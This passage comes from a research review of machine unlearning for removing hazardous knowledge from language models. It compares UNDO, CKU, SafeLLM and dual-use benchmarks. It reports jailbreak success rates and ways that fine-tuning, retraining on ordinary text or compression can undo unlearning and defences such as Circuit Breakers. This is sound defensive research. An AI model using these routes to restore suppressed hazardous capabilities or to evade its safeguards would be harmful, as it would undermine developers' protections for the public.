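Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean also suggested a way to turn suppression into removal. They trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to copy the English-only model. It later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, while the bilingual model learned it faster. The third model and the bilingual model had copied the English-only model equally well, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model already had in its parameters.

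A developer doesn't normally have a model that never learned the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore first suppressed the knowledge with an existing unlearning method, then trained a new model, the student, to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The student starts without the suppressed knowledge and can learn little of it from those outputs. They tested gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the material to be forgotten. In every case, the student relearned the forgotten ability more slowly than the unlearned model did.

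Training a whole new model is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's parameters and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus 0.06 times a random number. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one until it reaches at least 95% of the undamaged model's performance on the abilities it should keep, or has gone through the training data once. A higher α makes the forgotten ability harder to relearn, but the repair takes more computation.

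At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining and required labelling only 0.01% of the training data. These results come from small models and abilities with clear boundaries. On WMDP, UNDO also slowed relearning in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training. That is plausible, but they have not yet shown that a longer repair would remove hazardous knowledge without this loss.

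### Why the difference matters more for open-weight models

A company that keeps its model behind an interface can often accept suppression because its users can only send prompts, unless it also lets them fine-tune the model. It can filter requests and answers, watch for new jailbreaks and update the model when one succeeds. Hidden knowledge is still a risk, as the simple format changes in Ye and colleagues' tests show, but an attacker has to find a prompt that reaches it.

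Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it or run it without filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Toward Robust Unlearning for LLMs*, a 2024 workshop paper, calls existing alignment techniques superficial because fine-tuning can completely undo them. Its proposed methods kept accuracy on forgotten MMLU subjects near chance even after fine-tuning.

Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder, and found that with suitable training settings the model did as well as one without the defence. In a published model, suppression has to withstand any later retraining, including retraining for harmless reasons. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo Circuit Breaker's protection.

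This makes distillation especially attractive for open-weight models. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so if they plan to publish the small model, they could first unlearn the hazardous knowledge in the large one at little extra cost.

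## Can harmful knowledge be separated from useful knowledge?

Even a method that truly removed harmful knowledge would be a poor safeguard if it also removed knowledge that doctors, chemists and security engineers need. Defenders of unlearning assume that developers can target harmful knowledge without losing much else. Critics reply that the same facts often have both harmful and useful applications. Potassium nitrate, for example, is used in both bombs and fertiliser.

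### The argument from dual-use knowledge

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge from capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a fact, may be fairly localised in a model. A capability comes from combining many pieces, often from different fields, and each may be harmless by itself. A developer who wants to prevent a capability therefore has no single piece to delete.

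Barez and colleagues expect unlearning to get harder as its target gets harder to trace to specific training data. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest to remove. General knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. The hardest targets are capabilities that arise when a model combines basic skills such as understanding language and reasoning. They therefore consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, and doubt that unlearning can control capabilities.

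In chemistry, they argue, a model that has unlearned one way to make a harmful substance might find another route from different starting materials. In cybersecurity, it might reconstruct an attack from basic programming concepts. Like the argument about school chemistry, these examples depend on how well the model reasons. In biology, the overlap can be more direct. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that designing vaccine candidates draws on some of the same methods as making a virus spread more easily.

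Barez and colleagues also argue that unlearning can conflict with other safety measures. A model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations, and safeguards may need some of the knowledge that developers want to remove. A company could partly solve this by keeping the knowledge in a separate filter, but the filter wouldn't help the model write secure code. Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model that unlearns weapons knowledge may develop new synthesis routes that are harder to detect. This claim is much more speculative, and they describe no experiment in which it happened.

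### An experiment on entanglement

The way developers train a model may affect how much harmful and useful knowledge overlap inside it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles. They reserved a few parameters in each layer for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could change only those parameters, and the model had to handle some of the other articles with those parameters switched off. The longer this lasted, the more distinct the model's representations of biology became.

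The researchers then made each model unlearn biology with three methods, including RMU. They compared the models once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which is an increase of about 49% in perplexity. Under RMU and one other method, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much of their other knowledge as the ordinary model did. Under the third method, they lost about three quarters as much.

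This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, and that developers can reduce it. But the damage was greater in neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry than in distant ones. The experiment also separated biology from everything else, which is much easier than separating dangerous virology from vaccine research.

### Constrained Knowledge Unlearning

Most developers have to work with a model that someone has already trained. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), a jailbreak defence by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, tries to protect the useful parts of such a model:

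1. It scores the weights in the feed-forward layers by their importance for ordinary tasks.
2. It freezes the 80% with the highest scores.
3. It runs gradient ascent on harmful answers to the AdvBench questions, with a threshold like Eraser's to limit the forgetting.

The score of a weight w is

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right|\,\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss on an example from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.03 scores 0.003, so CKU would protect the first weight before the second.

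CKU assumes that enough harmful knowledge depends on the unfrozen 20%, but no step locates that knowledge. A weight that matters for virology but rarely for Alpaca's everyday tasks would get a low score, so CKU may leave specialist knowledge unprotected.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last two rows give results for an attack that changes how randomly the model picks its tokens, run with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

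| Attack | Original | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | CKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template, reworded questions | 10.79% | 8.15% | 0.72% | 0.48% |
| AutoDAN, reworded questions | 27.10% | 17.27% | 13.67% | 12.71% |
| GCG, training questions | 11.54% | 4.62% | 4.42% | 4.23% |
| Changed sampling, with system prompt | 19% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Changed sampling, no system prompt | 92% | 79% | 73% | 71% |

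CKU did slightly better than Safe Unlearning in every row, though refusal training on jailbreak prompts did better than both against GCG, at 2.31%. The template figures match those in Wang and colleagues' later comparison to two decimal places, so the two papers probably share some results and shouldn't count as independent tests.

The last row is a serious problem for the claim that CKU removes harmful knowledge, because the attack doesn't disguise the question. However, Li, Shi and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of the 71% may be harmless or meaningless. The questions also came from a different collection, and some may have covered subjects that CKU never targeted.

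CKU barely changed average accuracy on five general benchmarks, from 57.54% to 57.51%, and its MT-Bench score fell only from 6.35 to 6.26. But choosing the frozen weights at random worked almost as well as choosing them by score. In that comparison, GCG succeeded 2.16% of the time with random selection and 1.20% with scoring. Accuracy was 57.42% with random selection and 57.85% with scoring, a difference of less than half a percentage point that Li, Shi and colleagues call considerable. Most of the benefit may therefore come from changing only a small part of the model, whichever part it is.

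*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found in controlled experiments that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of parameters.

### SafeLLM

*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to locate the harmful knowledge in a model. The method has the model answer a prompt, then scores the answer for harm by combining an outside classifier's rating with the model's own. If the score is too high, it finds the token that the feed-forward layers contributed most to, with each contribution weighted by the token's probability. It then switches off those layers one at a time to find which contribute most to that token, and edits their weights.

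The edit is the solution to this problem:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)K_h - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta K_b\rVert \le \theta\,\lVert K_b\rVert$$

W is a layer's output weights and Δ is the change to them. K_h holds the activation patterns that lead to the harmful token, K_b holds patterns from harmless text, and V is the output the layer should give instead. The constant θ limits how much the edit may disturb the harmless patterns.

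Separation can fail when a harmful pattern is the sum of two harmless ones, k₁ + k₂. An edit Δ to the layer's weights changes the output for the harmful pattern by Δk₁ + Δk₂. If the edit leaves both harmless outputs unchanged, both terms are zero, so the harmful output doesn't change either. This is a simple case of Barez and colleagues' point that harmless facts can combine into harmful knowledge. Real patterns have thousands of dimensions and seldom overlap so exactly, so some separation is usually possible.

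The experiments with θ show that a model can be made to resist most jailbreaks without getting worse at following instructions, but that a higher θ can make it much worse. On Vicuna-7B, a θ of 0.2 cut jailbreak success from 84.1% to 3.1%, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it follows instructions, rose slightly from 66.6 to 68.8. Raising θ to 0.5 cut jailbreak success further, to 1.3%, but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 45.8.

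Li, Wu and colleagues also compared SafeLLM with other unlearning defences. The table shows jailbreak success on questions from StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | CKU | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.7% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.1% | 8.1% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |

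Safe Unlearning had a lower rate than SafeLLM on Llama-2, although the SafeLLM paper says that SafeLLM consistently has the lowest. The differences are small, so the extra work of tracing tokens seems to gain little over simpler methods.

Li, Wu and colleagues checked what the models still knew with two general tests, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, and scores changed by at most 0.1 points. They also asked Vicuna, after unlearning, three harmless questions close to the forgotten material: what computer viruses are, whether sexual assault is illegal, and what a certain surgical drug does. The drug had appeared in a harmful answer about poisoning a dog. The model answered all three well, which is encouraging, but three encyclopaedia-style questions can't show that it kept its knowledge of a whole field.

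### Whether SafeLLM's forgetting is irreversible

Li, Wu and colleagues describe SafeLLM's forgetting as irreversible. Their evidence is that after unlearning, jailbreaks of the same kinds mostly failed, though some still worked, and harmful answers had become extremely improbable. But they didn't try to reverse the forgetting, for example by retraining the model, which is how Deeb and Roger tested unlearning.

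On Llama-2, the perplexity of harmful answers to the training questions rose from about 17 to 7.9 billion. As with Safe Unlearning, this is far worse than random guessing, which also suggests that the harmful knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

Compression is another useful test, because people often shrink open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when each parameter is stored in four bits. Four bits allow 16 values, so rounding could erase a small edit. SafeLLM's edits are deliberately limited, which might make them vulnerable, but Li, Wu and colleagues did not test this.

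SafeLLM may also edit the wrong part of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. It suggests that editing the lookup parts should be more robust, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that is still in the model. SafeLLM starts from the output token, so it may find the parts that produce one answer but miss those that look up the fact.

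### Whether locating knowledge would help

It is hard to check whether a method edits the right parameters, because nobody knows where an ordinary model keeps a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by planting the personal details of invented people in parameters they chose at random. They measured how often an unlearning method changed a parameter that held the details more than it changed one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

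The best of three existing methods scored 0.515 on email addresses, while a simple gradient method that was given the parameters to edit scored 0.915. The gradient method also forgot the addresses well and leaked the fewest after further training, but it had no such advantage for phone numbers and driving licences. One of the other two existing methods was AlphaEdit, from the family of editing techniques that SafeLLM draws on.

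Precise targeting can therefore help, but existing methods don't achieve it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that existing methods barely alter the parameters that encode a concept, while deleting those parameters directly removes the knowledge. Both results are more hopeful than the critics' argument suggests. However, Boglioni and colleagues put the facts to forget and the facts to keep in different parameters, so their experiment assumes the separation that dual-use knowledge may lack.

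### What general benchmarks miss

MMLU's average can hide the loss of a narrow field, as RMU's effect on virology showed. The tests used to evaluate CKU and SafeLLM are even less sensitive to such a loss. They cover everyday reasoning, elementary science and common misconceptions, so a model could forget most of virology without its scores changing. The models also scored only about 32% to 35% on OpenBookQA, where guessing gives 25%.

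A better test would compare harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built such a test from 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples on 68 dual-use concepts, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. They trained models on both halves of each pair, then made them unlearn the harmful halves and had a judge model score their answers. The separation score is the average helpfulness of the harmless answers minus the average harmfulness of the harmful ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

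| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless halves and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless halves only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent would score very well on a test of harmful answers alone, but it made the model nearly useless on the same subjects. RMU was the best of the four unlearning methods on this model, but it achieved half the separation of a model that never trained on the harmful halves. RMU's separation improved with size on Qwen models, from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion.

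The test has weaknesses. Different models wrote the harmful and harmless answers, so an unlearning method might separate them by style. The harmful material was also added by fine-tuning, which may make it easier to remove than knowledge from a model's original training.

Experts in a specialised field could write difficult but harmless questions that require the same facts as the answers a model was trained to forget. If the model has unlearned how to contaminate a water supply, for example, they could ask it how long chlorine takes to kill various microbes. Asking each question in both neutral and alarming words would help distinguish lost knowledge from over-refusal. Evaluators should report the results for each field separately, alongside those of a model trained on filtered data.

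### Procedures, intent and context

Some harms depend on a definite procedure, such as the materials and steps for making a bomb. Unlearning has a clear target in these cases, and a model may be able to lose the procedure while keeping general facts about the materials. Other harms depend on who is asking and why. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about a security flaw, which a professional needs in order to fix the flaw and an attacker can use to exploit it. Both use the same model, so unlearning can't remove the information for one and keep it for the other. Barez and colleagues therefore call for controls on who can access such knowledge. The more dispersed harms that Safe Unlearning failed to reach may not depend on any dangerous knowledge that could be removed.

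Kale and Harris's results complicate this distinction. On Llama-3.1-8B, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) was among the three best-separated concepts under all four unlearning methods. Chemical synthesis was among the three worst under two of them, even though it involves definite procedures. This may be because a request to deceive someone often makes its purpose clear, while harmful and harmless syntheses share many steps. If so, the models were partly learning to recognise bad intentions, as they do in refusal training, and an attacker could hide those intentions. The benchmark also excludes inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it doesn't test the procedures that worry safety researchers most.

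Because harmful and useful knowledge overlap, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to mark hazardous knowledge internally instead of removing it. The aim is for the model to refuse hazardous questions and still answer harmless ones. Like other methods that leave the knowledge in place, this suits closed models better than open-weight ones.
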